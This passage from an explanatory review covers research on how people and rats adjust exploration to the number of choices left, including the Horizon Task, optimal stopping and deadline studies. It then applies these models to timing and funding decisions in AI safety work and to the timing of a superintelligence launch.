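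### Directed and random exploration

In the Horizon Task, described earlier, people are told which of two slot machines to play for four draws, then choose freely between them. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, compared the first free choice in games with one free choice and games with six. In the six-choice games, participants were more drawn to the machine they knew less about, which psychologists call directed exploration because the person is seeking information. Their choices were also noisier, which psychologists call random exploration because the person tries a worse-looking option by chance.

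Directed and random exploration are hard to tell apart in an ordinary bandit task. People mostly pull the arms that pay well, so they soon know the most about the arms that look best. When they then pull a bad-looking arm, it is usually also one they know little about, so the choice could be either directed or random. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, explain how the four dictated draws avoid this problem.

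In some games, participants see one draw from one machine and three from the other. Another draw would double what they have seen of the first machine but add only a third to what they have seen of the second. If people pick the first machine more often when they have six choices left, they are probably seeking information. In the remaining games, participants see two draws from each machine, so neither offers more information. If people pick the machine with the lower average more often in longer games, their choices have become noisier.

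Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, repeated the experiment with 80 students. They analysed 65, excluding 15 whose late choices were not clearly better than chance. Including those 15 did not change the main results. Participants played 154 games on average and could leave sooner if they played better.

Both directed and random exploration increased with the horizon. The average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across participants was 0.86 for directed exploration and 0.99 for random exploration, based on the published test statistics. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large.

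The researchers also fitted a model in which a participant picks the right-hand machine when

ΔR + A × ΔI + b + noise

is greater than zero. ΔR is how much higher the right-hand machine's average has been so far. ΔI is 1 if the right-hand machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the left-hand one is, and 0 if participants have seen two draws from each. The number b allows for a habit of favouring one side. A is the information bonus, measured in points. If A is 5, a machine with one draw of 47 is as attractive as a machine that has averaged 52 over three draws. Both A and the spread of the noise were larger in games with six free choices.

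### Is noisier choice really exploration?

Noise in a person's choices can help them learn, because it leads them to try options they would otherwise ignore. But choices could also become noisier in longer games just because those games are harder to think through. The extra variation would then be error, even if it produced useful information.

Wang and Wilson tested one possible source of the noise by secretly giving participants the same four draws twice, in games several minutes apart. If people were reacting to some detail of the draws that the model leaves out, such as the order of the payoffs, they should have made the same choice both times. They often switched, and did so more often in games with six free choices. Wang and Wilson estimate that details of the draws account for about 14% of the variability, with a plausible range from 5% to 29%. The other 86% could be true randomness,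 or it could come from wandering attention or memories of earlier games.

When the horizon was longer, the noise that came from the draws and the noise from other sources grew by about the same ratio. One explanation is that people give less weight to payoffs in longer games. In the model, halving the weight on ΔR has the same effect on choices as doubling all the other terms, including both kinds of noise. Giving payoffs less weight would make sense as a way of exploring, since a low payoff matters less to someone who will have time to make up for it. The experiment cannot show whether people do this in order to learn.

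Some evidence suggests that directed and random exploration depend on different brain processes. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily suppress the right frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in 25 people. In games with six free choices, this reduced the information bonus by about 4.8 points compared with stimulating a control site on the top of the head. It had no clear effect on the bonus in games with one free choice, or on random exploration in either kind of game. The sample was small, and the key result was only moderately strong (p = 0.036).

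Zajkowski and colleagues also found that, over the six free choices, people became less likely to pick the less familiar machine and less likely to pick the one with the lower average. One would expect this as the end of a game gets closer. But people also learn more about the machines as the horizon shrinks within a game, so the comparison between first choices is much better evidence that the horizon itself matters.

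### Larger samples

The biggest test of this kind used the apple-picking game. Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, recruited 580 people online and preregistered their predictions. Participants tried to pick the largest apples from three trees. Before choosing, they saw up to three apples already picked from each tree. In some rounds they could pick one apple, and in others six.

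| Participants' choice | Only pick | First of six picks | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with the highest average so far | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.80 |
| Tree with no apples picked yet | 36.8% | 46.1% | 0.75 |
| Tree known to be poor | 3.9% | 5.0% | 0.43 |

The effect size in the last column is on a scale from 0 to 1 and mostly reflects how consistently people shifted in the same direction, so it is a poor measure of how far they shifted. Picks of the poor tree rose by only about one percentage point, while picks of the unfamiliar tree rose by more than nine. Most of the extra exploration therefore went to the unfamiliar tree, the option people could learn the most from.

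When participants had six picks, their first apple was smaller on average than the apple they got when they had only one pick. Their average over all six picks was larger, however, as expected if early exploration improves later choices.

More impulsive participants picked the poor tree more often, but Dubois and Hauser found no sign that the horizon affected them differently from anyone else. Someone can explore a lot in general and still cut back when little time remains, so the relevant measure here is the change between horizons. The fitted model gave unfamiliar trees a bonus of 1.9 even with a single pick, when new information was useless, and a bonus of 2.9 with six picks.

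In *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* (2026), Tyrer, Nikolova and colleagues gave the same game to 122 people in Denmark. These players also chose the best-looking tree less often, and the other two types more often, when they had six picks.

The evidence for random exploration is less consistent. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested 236 people on the Horizon Task and retested 175 of them six weeks later. The numbers below are the estimated effects of the longer horizon in their model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

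| Type of exploration | First session | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | 0.81 (0.48 to 1.14) | 1.18 (0.76 to 1.59) |
| Random | 0.74 (0.07 to 1.35) | −0.07 (−0.86 to 0.71) |

The effect on directed exploration was clear in both sessions. The effect on random exploration was barely distinguishable from zero in the first session and no longer detectable in the second, though the second interval is wide enough that a fairly large effect could still exist. These results, together with the doubts about what the noise means, make the effect on directed exploration the firmer finding.

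Witte and colleagues also found that the Horizon Task is unreliable for measuring how individuals differ. A person's horizon effect in the first session only weakly predicted their effect in the second, with reliabilities of 0.30 for directed exploration and 0.11 for random exploration, where 1 would be perfect. This is partly because each effect is a difference between two noisy measurements. The task can still show that people on average explore less when the horizon is short.

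### Trips of different lengths

All these experiments compare one choice left with six. Measuring how exploration falls between and beyond those points requires a task in which people decide at many different distances from the end.

Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019) did this in *Sources of suboptimality in a minimalistic explore-exploit task*, with 49 participants in a laboratory and 143 online. Their task was a version of the restaurant problem with trips of five to ten days and restaurant values drawn from a normal distribution. People explored more when more days were left (regression coefficient 0.545, where zero means no relationship). But they also responded to the total length of the trip, which should not matter given the number of days left and the value of the best restaurant so far.

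Suppose two visitors each have five days left and know of equally good restaurants. One is starting a five-day trip and heard about the restaurant from a friend, and the other is halfway through a ten-day trip. The optimal rule gives them the same threshold. A rule based on the proportion of the trip remaining would give the first visitor, with 100% left, a higher threshold than the second, with 50% left. Song and colleagues' results fit this proportional rule.

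Christian, Russek and Griffiths ran a much larger version with 2,520 people in the United States. Each person made only one trip, of 7, 14 or 28 nights, so the results show how people approach the problem without practice. They earned a bonus proportional to their total score. The restaurants' values came from one of the four distributions described earlier, scaled to an average of 50. Participants saw 84 sample values beforehand, so they had a fair idea of what to expect.

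To observe late decisions, which are normally rare, the experimenters secretly capped the value of new restaurants for part of the trip. During that time, every new restaurant was worth less than the optimal threshold for that night, so it was never right to settle on one immediately, but it could become right later.

For example, on a 28-night trip with uniform values, the threshold on the first night is 84, so a participant who finds a restaurant worth 75 that night should keep exploring. If the cap keeps them from finding anything much better, the choice between exploring and returning to their best restaurant becomes close when nine nights are left, because the threshold has dropped to 75. Christian and colleagues used seven versions of the cap, from no cap to one that lasted for the first six-sevenths of the trip.

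The cap may have led some participants to doubt, after a long run of mediocre restaurants, that the city was as good as the samples suggested. That doubt would have given them a reason besides the lack of time to settle late in the trip.

The researchers estimated each threshold by finding how good the best restaurant so far had to be for people to be equally likely to explore or return. These thresholds fell as the trip went on, for every distribution and every length of trip. People's thresholds fell by about the same amount each night, whereas the optimal threshold falls fastest near the end. Every straight-line model the researchers tried fitted people's choices better than the optimal rule did.

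The best of these models used the proportion of nights remaining, as Song and colleagues had suggested. It had the same slope for all 12 combinations of distribution and trip length. The evidence for a single slope is weaker than the evidence for a straight line, because one standard model-comparison score favoured a single slope while another, which penalises extra parameters less, favoured separate slopes.

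People also adjusted their thresholds to the kind of city they were in. Thresholds were highest for the exponential and power-law distributions, where a new restaurant could be exceptionally good, lower for the uniform distribution, and lowest for the triangular. The optimal thresholds follow the same order.

People responded to time running out within a trip, but they did not adjust correctly to the trip's total length. Halfway through a trip with uniform values, the optimal threshold is 79 if the trip lasts 28 nights and 73 if it lasts 14. In the fitted model, however, people on longer trips had lower thresholds at the same stage.

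The Horizon Task cannot show whether people use the number of choices left or the proportion left. At the first free choice, one of five draws (20%) remains in the shorter game, and six of ten (60%) remain in the longer game. Someone using either measure would explore more in the longer game.

### Extra exploration at the start

On the first few nights, people explored even more than the straight line implied. Christian and colleagues accounted for this by adding a bonus to the threshold that was largest on the first night and halved after a fixed number of nights. The bonus clearly improved the model's fit.

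They suggest that people may have been reluctant to commit to the first restaurant they tried because they were making only one trip. Neither Song and colleagues nor a similar 2020 study by Sang and colleagues found this early bonus. Participants in both experiments repeated the task many times and may have become more comfortable settling early. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has yet compared the first trip with later ones under the same conditions.

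### How much the simple rule costs

Participants whose restaurants had no cap earned nearly as much as the optimal rule would have. The best straight-line threshold does almost as well as the optimal one for all four distributions. Part of the participants' small shortfall came from inconsistent choices rather than from using a straight-line threshold. One group beat the optimal rule's expected score because of one very lucky participant.

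A straight line loses few points because a wrong choice near the threshold barely lowers the expected total. Suppose a visitor with 14 nights left has found a restaurant worth 84 points a night. The threshold is 79, so the visitor should settle, for a total of 1,176 points over the remaining nights. Trying one more restaurant would lower the expected total by about 17 points, or 1.5%.

High earnings are therefore weak evidence that people respond to the horizon in the right way. On a seven-night trip with uniform values, the optimal rule earns an average of 491 points, while a constant threshold of 65, which ignores the approaching end, earns 489. Under either rule, a visitor usually finds a good restaurant within a few nights, and the thresholds for later nights then make no difference. The late decisions that the cap made visible are much better evidence of falling thresholds than the scores.

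This also means participants had little to gain from working out the exact curve. Christian and colleagues interpret the straight line as a sensible way to save mental effort.

### When people cannot go back

The straight line also appears in a task without recall. In *A linear threshold model for optimal stopping behavior*, Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) offered participants ten airline tickets one at a time, with normally distributed prices. As in the Moser problem, participants had to accept or reject each ticket when it was offered.

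Working backwards from the last ticket gives the smallest discount from the average price that a buyer should accept, here in standard deviations.

| Ticket | Tickets still to come | Smallest discount to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 | 1.22 |
| 3rd | 7 | 1.09 |
| 5th | 5 | 0.91 |
| 7th | 3 | 0.63 |
| 9th | 1 | 0 |

The buyer should relax this standard by only 0.31 over the first four steps, but by 0.91 over the next four. According to Christian and colleagues' account of the experiment, people instead relaxed it at a steady rate. They also adjusted it to the distribution of prices, as restaurant visitors did. Every sequence had ten tickets, so the experiment cannot show whether people tracked the number of tickets left or the proportion left.

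### Do people think about how they will use the information?

A person could explore less near the end without thinking about the value of information. They might have learned that it is normal to try things early and settle down later. A better test is to vary how often someone will be able to use a particular discovery.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, gave people prospects that they could approach or avoid. In the first set of experiments, they varied how many times participants could expect to meet the same prospect again. People explored more when they expected more future encounters. The increase was gradual, as the theory predicts, so participants were not just treating the last encounter differently from all the others.

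In the second set, participants did not know how many encounters remained, as is common outside the laboratory. But they knew they would meet some prospects more often than others, and they explored the more frequent ones more. Rich and Gureckis conclude that people take the future into account when they explore, even when they don't know how many choices they have left.

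## Where do people and animals depart from the theory?

People in the restaurant experiments responded to the approaching end, though not optimally. In some other experiments, the number of choices left had little effect on exploration, or the opposite of the effect the theory predicts. Outside the laboratory, people near an end sometimes return to old favourites and sometimes hurry to try things they have been putting off.

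### Quitting with no way back

In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues gave each participant 100 presses to use on a series of buttons. Each press earned one point or nothing, and each button had its own fixed but unknown chance of earning the point. Participants could switch to a new button at any time without penalty, but could never go back to an old one. The game combines the noisy payoffs of a bandit with the secretary problem's ban on recall, so exploring means quitting the current button.

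Under the optimal rule, a player never leaves a button that has not yet failed, and immediately leaves one that has failed at least as often as it has succeeded. If a button has failed, but less often than it has succeeded, the decision depends on how many presses remain. The table gives the smallest number of remaining presses at which the player should quit.

| Successes so far | One failure | Two failures | Four failures |
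|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | always quit | always quit |
| 3 | 39 | 5 | always quit |
| 5 | 190 | 19 | 3 |
| 9 | 1,385 | 86 | 13 |

After nine successes and one failure, the player estimates that the button succeeds 83% of the time. One new button in six is better than that, but finding one and confirming that it is better would take many presses. Switching to a new button is therefore worthwhile only if at least 1,385 presses remain, which is never the case in a game of 100.

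After nine successes and eight failures on a button, a player should stay with it if one press is left but switch to a new button if two are left. The current button's estimated success rate is 10/19, or about 0.53, which beats the 0.50 that a new button offers on average. With two presses left, staying earns 1.05 on average. A new button earns 0.50 on the first press. If that press succeeds, the button's estimated rate rises to 2/3, and if it fails, the player can switch to another new button worth 1/2. Switching therefore earns 1.08 on average.

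The researchers recruited 3,632 people and analysed the choices of 3,390. The participants broadly played well. At least 97% of the time, they kept a button that had never failed. They tried about eight to eleven buttons on average, depending on how good the best available buttons were. A player following the optimal rule tries about nine when every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

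People held on to poor buttons for too long. When a button's failures outnumbered its successes by two, they still kept it close to half the time, although a replacement was free. They abandoned nearly all such buttons before the gap reached five. People probably held on slightly longer than these figures suggest, because the researchers excluded anyone who let the gap reach 20.

Participants might have had a good reason for patience. The instructions said that all success rates were equally likely, but the best buttons paid only 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Someone who noticed that new buttons were disappointing would be right to keep a mediocre one. But people persisted equally long in all three groups, so this probably explains little of their patience. Sukhov and colleagues suggest that people were optimistic, were reluctant to write off past effort, or neglected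 what another button might have earned. Their experiment was not designed to distinguish these explanations.

The effect of the horizon is harder to interpret. People quit less often as the game went on, as the theory predicts, but by then many of them had found a good button. The researchers therefore looked only at buttons with one to five successes and one to four failures, and estimated the separate effects of successes, failures and presses left. With successes and failures held constant, people were slightly more likely to quit a button when fewer presses remained. Going from 90 presses left to ten raised the odds of quitting by about 60%, as much as one additional failure did. In the same kind of model fitted to the optimal rule, that change lowered the odds by about 98%.

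This reversal does not necessarily mean that anyone became more restless near the end, because the researchers fitted one model to all the players' decisions together. Patient players settle early, and by the last 20 presses their button has far more than five successes. Players still judging a barely tested button by then are mostly those who quit easily, and they may have quit just as easily at the start. The Horizon Task avoids this problem by showing the same people similar evidence with different numbers of choices left. Still, differences between players would have to be very large to hide anything close to the optimal response, so the finding that people responded far too weakly is more secure than the finding that they responded in the wrong direction.

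### Rats that explored less in longer games

Wang, Gerken and colleagues, in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, adapted the Horizon Task for rats. In each game, two feeders in a circular arena each gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water, from zero to five. In most versions, a blinking light first guided the rat to one feeder, either once or three times. The rat then chose freely between that feeder and the untried one, either once or several times.

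The untried feeder gives 2.5 drops on average. With one choice left, a rat should try it only if the familiar feeder gives two drops or fewer. With six choices left, the rat should also try it when the familiar feeder gives three. On average, the first visit yields half a drop less than the familiar feeder would, but each of the five later choices yields half a drop more. If the familiar feeder gives four drops, the rat should stay with it even with six choices left. The longer horizon therefore changes the best decision for only one of the six possible rewards, so a rat that ignored the horizon would lose little.

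In the first experiment, six rats played games with one, six or 15 free choices, with different lengths on different days. The researchers found no clear effect of the horizon. Changes in training or body weight between days could have hidden an effect, so a second experiment mixed games with one choice and games with six in the same session. In most sessions, the starting place indicated the game's length. Four rats played 5,587 games and tried the unknown feeder less often when they had six choices ahead than when they had one. In a smaller set of sessions, only the pitch of a sound indicated the length, and the result was in the same direction. In contrast, forty students who played a matched game on a computer explored more when they had more choices left.

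The evidence for a true reversal in rats is moderate. The study's model gives a 96% probability that the rats were less inclined to explore in longer games when they chose the first feeder themselves, 89% after one guided visit and 76% after three. All four animals were males of one strain. It is safer to conclude that a longer horizon did not increase exploration in these rats than to conclude that it reduces exploration in rats generally.

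The rats did respond sensibly to the size of the reward. In the first experiment, they tried the unknown feeder 95% of the time when the familiar one gave nothing, and 28% of the time when it gave five drops. Since five drops was the maximum, the unknown feeder could not have given more, so something other than the prospect of a larger reward must sometimes have drawn them to it.

Volatility might explain the reversal. The feeders' values change after every game, so they change more often when games are short. A rat that did not understand the structure of the games might notice only that its surroundings kept changing, and so explore more. To test this, Wang and colleagues had four rats play 309 games of six choices in which both feeders gave a random number of drops on every visit. The rats explored more than they had when rewards were constant, but their choices also became noisier. Between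 short and long games, the tendency to explore had changed but the noise had not. The researchers conclude that volatility alone cannot explain the reversal.

This argument is reasonable but not decisive. It relies on finding no difference in noise among only four animals. The test also used a different kind of change. In a short game, a feeder gives the same amount until the game ends, so a rat can learn its value, whereas the random games gave the rats nothing to learn. The rats had also trained for a long time in the earlier experiments.

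The researchers also consider other explanations. Running across an arena takes more effort than pressing a key, so rats may settle for a feeder that is good enough. This could explain why they did not explore more in longer games, but not why they explored less. Rats in longer games may also put off trying the other feeder because they can do it later, whereas a one-choice game gives them only one chance. This would make them explore less on the first free choice, the one the researchers compared. However, in the six-choice games of the first experiment, rats switched feeders on 59% of first free choices and only about 26% of later ones, so they did not generally put off exploring.

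Very few studies have tested how animals respond to the horizon. Wang and colleagues cite only one besides their own, a 1979 thesis on great tits.

### Fewer choices or less time to think

A deadline can reduce the number of choices left, the time available for each choice, or both. In most of the experiments on the horizon, people could think for as long as they liked. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) instead kept the number of choices the same and varied the time for each one.

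Ninety-nine participants played 40 rounds of a bandit game with four arms and 20 choices per round. In some rounds they could take as long as they wanted. In others they had 400 milliseconds for each choice and earned nothing if they were too slow.

Under time pressure, people explored less and earned less. Their odds of repeating the previous choice rose by 40%. With unlimited time, one extra point of uncertainty about an arm's average reward attracted them as much as 0.26 extra points of expected reward, but under pressure this fell to 0.16. The phase around the third choice of a round, when they normally tried less familiar arms, almost disappeared.

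This effect differs from that of a short horizon, which makes information worth less because fewer choices remain. In the hurried rounds, information was worth just as much because participants still had up to 20 choices in which to use it, but they had less time to work out where to look. In the unhurried rounds, people took longer to choose uncertain options, which fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues regard the switch to simpler choices as a sensible way to save mental effort, even though it lowered people's earnings.

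The direction of the effect may depend on the task. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made people and monkeys more eager to pick uncertain options. So if a team stops trying new ideas just before a deadline, an observer cannot tell whether the team judged that too little time remained to benefit from them or was too rushed to consider them.

### Impatient people and curious children

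A person who cares little about later rewards should gain little from exploring. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, tested this with 82 students. They measured the students' impatience with 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer 55 dollars today or 75 dollars in 61 days, and had them play the Horizon Task. The table compares the theory's predictions with the correlations between impatience and choosing the less familiar machine.

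| Choice of the less familiar machine | Predicted correlation with impatience | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One choice left | None | 0.35 |
| Six choices left | Negative | −0.01 |
| Increase from one choice to six | Negative | −0.30 |

The last row fits the theory's prediction, but the first two rows show that the theory gives the wrong reason for it. Impatient students sought no less information than patient students when it was useful. They picked the less familiar machine more often when the information was useless, which left less room for an increase when it became useful. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may also be more willing to take risks, which would draw them to the less familiar machine at either horizon. The study did not measure attitudes to risk, so this remains a guess.

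Impatience of this kind probably shouldn't directly affect play in such a game. The questions concern delays of a week to six months. At the students' average discount rate, waiting one minute for a reward would lower its value by about 0.002%, far too little to affect a choice between slot machines. Any connection would have to come from a broader trait that affects both the students' answers and their play. The horizon also had a weaker effect on directed exploration in this group than in most others. Students chose the less familiar machine 51% of the time with one choice left and 55% with six, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

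Age is a more familiar example of a changing horizon. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that humans evolved a long, protected childhood that lets them explore widely before they have to pursue practical goals. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* explains that it could be best to explore more when young because children know less about the world and have longer to use what they learn. It adds that researchers still do not know why people explore less as they grow up.

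In a game with a fixed number of choices, the number of years someone has left to live should not affect how much they explore. Yet children explore a great deal in such games. *Beyond Rewards* (Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik, 2025) describes earlier research in which American children aged three to eight chose uncertain options at very high rates, even when this earned them fewer rewards and the experimenter had told them to seek rewards. Adults explored much less. In the paper's new studies, both children and adults took the horizon into account. A child can therefore explore far more than an adult and still explore less when fewer choices remain.

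Results from the apple-picking game are less clear. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, 97 London pupils in three age groups played the game. Pupils aged 8–9 and 12–13 picked from a tree they knew to be poor more often than those aged 16–17. The two older groups chose the best-looking tree less often when they had six picks than when they had one, while the youngest showed no clear change. But the evidence that this response differed between age groups was weak (p = 0.095), so the study does not show that young children ignore the horizon.

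Children's experience may also affect how much they explore. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, Xu, Harms and colleagues (2023) gave the Horizon Task to children aged 10 to 13, in two studies with about 80 children each. Those who described their lives as less predictable chose the less familiar machine less often, especially when they had six choices left. They did not put immediate rewards ahead of information, as they would have if they had simply discounted the future. Instead, they tended to repeat familiar choices even when those paid less, which suggests habit. The theory predicts less exploration when the world may soon change, because a discovery is then worth less, but the machines were just as reliable for these children as for everyone else.

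Xu and colleagues found no such link in a second game, in which children decided when to leave a tree that was running out of apples. Parents' reports of stressful events also did not predict how much a child explored. The studies are correlational, so they cannot show that unpredictability caused the habit.

### Endings outside the laboratory

In many of these games, the screen shows exactly how many choices remain. A real deadline is more often a date, so people have to estimate how many choices they can make before it. They can also put off choosing altogether, and the last occasion may matter to them for its own sake.

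Winet and O'Brien (2023), in *Ending on a familiar note*, studied how people choose between something new and an old favourite when they think an opportunity is ending. They ran eight experiments with 5,889 people in total. In the first, participants imagined choosing, for example, between a restaurant they already loved and a new one they would love to try. Some also imagined that this would be their last visit to any restaurant for a while. Three later experiments used other kinds of ending.

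| Ending | Chose the familiar option near the end | Chose it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined last chance, online participants | 42% | 34% |
| Imagined last chance, university participants | 39% | 31% |
| Imagined last chance, business students | 45% | 25% |
| New Year's resolution four days away | 68% | 44% (a month later) |
| A week without a favourite pleasure | 66% | 55% |
| Restaurant voucher, after writing about how few outings lay ahead | 67% | 49% |

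The shift towards old favourites is in the direction the theory predicts, although most people in the imagined scenarios still chose something new. But people seem to make this shift for a different reason. In later experiments, Winet and O'Brien found that people wanted to end on a personally meaningful experience, and that an old favourite was more likely to provide one. Someone with this motive might choose the favourite for a last dinner even if they knew exactly how good the new restaurant was, in which case the value of information would play no part in the decision.

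Little of this evidence concerns real deadlines. The first experiment was entirely hypothetical. The New Year's resolutions were real, and 257 people answered on all three dates, but they were only choosing the topic of a follow-up task that never took place. Everyone also went through the dates in the same order, so the season could have affected their answers. The third survey, in which 48% chose the familiar option, fell on 28 March 2020, when the pandemic had closed many restaurants, so it was a poor example of a time without endings. The researchers made up the week of abstinence and told participants so afterwards. The voucher was real for the winner of a draw, but it expired after a month in both groups, which differed only in what they had just written. All of these endings were also temporary. The experiments therefore show more about how people choose when they have an ending in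 mind than about what they do as time runs out.

Contrary to the theory, some real deadlines increase exploration. The National's *A message to you*, a newspaper column, describes research by Shu and Gneezy on putting off pleasant experiences. People given café vouchers were more likely to use them if the vouchers expired sooner. Those with more time said afterwards that they had kept meaning to go. The researchers saw the same pattern in sightseeing, where residents often put off visiting local attractions until they are about to move away.

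A first visit to a café can count as exploration in the models, because anyone who likes it can go back. Visiting a landmark once just to have seen it does not count, because the visitor doesn't expect to use what they learn. Under the models, people should try a new café early, when they have the most time to return if it is good. But Feynman's visitor has to eat out every night, so the only alternative to a new restaurant is an old one. A resident can also stay at home and put off the new café until next month, as long as the deadline is further away than that. A nearer deadline can therefore lead people who procrastinate to try more new things, even though each discovery has less time left to be useful.

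## How have these models been applied to AI safety strategy?

People who work on AI safety try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows how long they have before advanced AI arrives. If it is decades away, they have time to test unfamiliar approaches, but if it is two years away, they may do better to concentrate on the best approach they already have.

In a bandit model of AI safety strategy, each research agenda or policy strategy would be an arm. A round would be a period of work, such as three months, and the reward would be how much that work reduces risk. The horizon would be the time left until advanced AI makes the choice moot. A team would explore by spending a round on an unfamiliar agenda that it expects to be less productive than its current one.

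Feynman's rule can show how much the horizon might matter. Suppose a team learns exactly how good an agenda is after working on it for one quarter, and can always return to an earlier agenda. Each agenda's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the team's current one is worth 0.75 a quarter.

| Time left | Quarters left | Threshold | Expected gain from trying one new agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
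| 5 years | 20 | 0.817 | 0.34 |
| 18 months | 6 | 0.710 | −0.09 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.586 | −0.22 |

The team should look for something better if it has five years left, but stay where it is if it has only 18 months. The real numbers could be very different, since nobody knows how the value of research agendas is distributed. Most people who have reasoned about AI safety this way have used only part of the mapping or applied similar mathematics to a different decision.

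### The 37% rule for a career

The most literal application comes from an online discussion about planning a career in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One commenter gave a median forecast of 15 years until dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The commenter applied the 37% rule and concluded that it would be reasonable to explore for five or six years before settling on a problem.

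Using the same forecast, the commenter then considered earlier starting points for the exploring. Including four years of earlier work, some of it in software engineering, made the whole period 19 years and left about three years to explore. Including a computer science degree as well made the period 23 years, eight of which had already passed, and left less than one year to explore.

The rule needs a definite start and end, and a career has neither. It also assumes that only the best choice counts and that its timing does not matter. For the employer described earlier, who gains value in every slot after the hire, the cutoff is about 20%, or three years out of 15. The commenter's 15 years was also a median forecast, so it implied an even chance that time would run out sooner.

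### When to do which kind of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risks does the most good. These are risks that threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. Ord used no formal model, but several of his arguments depend on the time horizon.

He argues for waiting because the distant future is hard to predict. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same work done later would benefit from better information. Unlike in a bandit problem, some of this information arrives without any effort.

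Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. One is what Ord calls course setting, the closest of his categories to exploration. He gives the example of a movement that is training the wrong specialists and loses less if it finds out sooner. Training, better organisation and recruiting others to the cause also have longer to produce benefits if people start early. Some research has to happen in stages, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this point, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

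He suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. That is plausible over a long horizon. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one extra hour of capacity becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 after five years and 1.4 after two.

When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He therefore recommended giving more weight to course setting, training and growth over the next decade, and more to research on specific risks after that. He guessed that research on specific risks in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. That decade is now over, so even on the original forecast the balance should have begun to shift towards research on specific risks, and a shorter forecast would shift it further.

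### Spending now or saving

Funders face a similar choice between spending money now and investing it to spend later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

With their best guesses for the constants, the stock of research R changes each year by

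x^0.3 − 0.03R,

where x is the year's spending on research. The second term represents research that becomes outdated. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research, so it is cheaper to spread the money out. Leaving aside interest and outdated research, ten units of money spread over ten years buy ten units of research. The same money spent over two years buys 3.2.

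Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer multiply this chance by the probability that AGI arrives at each date, add up the results with a discount of 2% a year, and use a computer to search for the spending plan with the highest total. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

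| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending at every level of difficulty, because saving is useful only if there is time to spend the money later. The effect is largest when the problem is hard. However, the model doesn't include exploration, since it has no untested options and the funder learns nothing from the results of earlier spending. The table therefore shows how fast to spend but not whether to try new agendas.

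The funder should sometimes plan for an unlikely AGI arrival date. If AGI will probably come late but influence is essential and will soon become much more expensive, the funder should spend heavily now. Saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one is less often the right choice. It requires a poor chance of success in the near term, a steep improvement that the funder can reach in a few decades, a low discount rate, and influence that either stays affordable or matters little.

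Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the inputs are rough. Users can set about 40 parameters, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each of his own estimates, but sometimes no more. The model leaves out most research by people the funder doesn't pay, which they consider its biggest weakness for long timelines. The estimate of available money relied partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a month later.

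### When to launch superintelligence

The most developed stopping problem in this area is when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks for the launch date that maximises the expected remaining life of people already alive. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime.

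Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

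With a choice of dates, the calculation is more interesting. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. Launching after t years gives an expected remaining life of

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope to zero gives a threshold, and the best time to launch is as soon as the risk is no higher than

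(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

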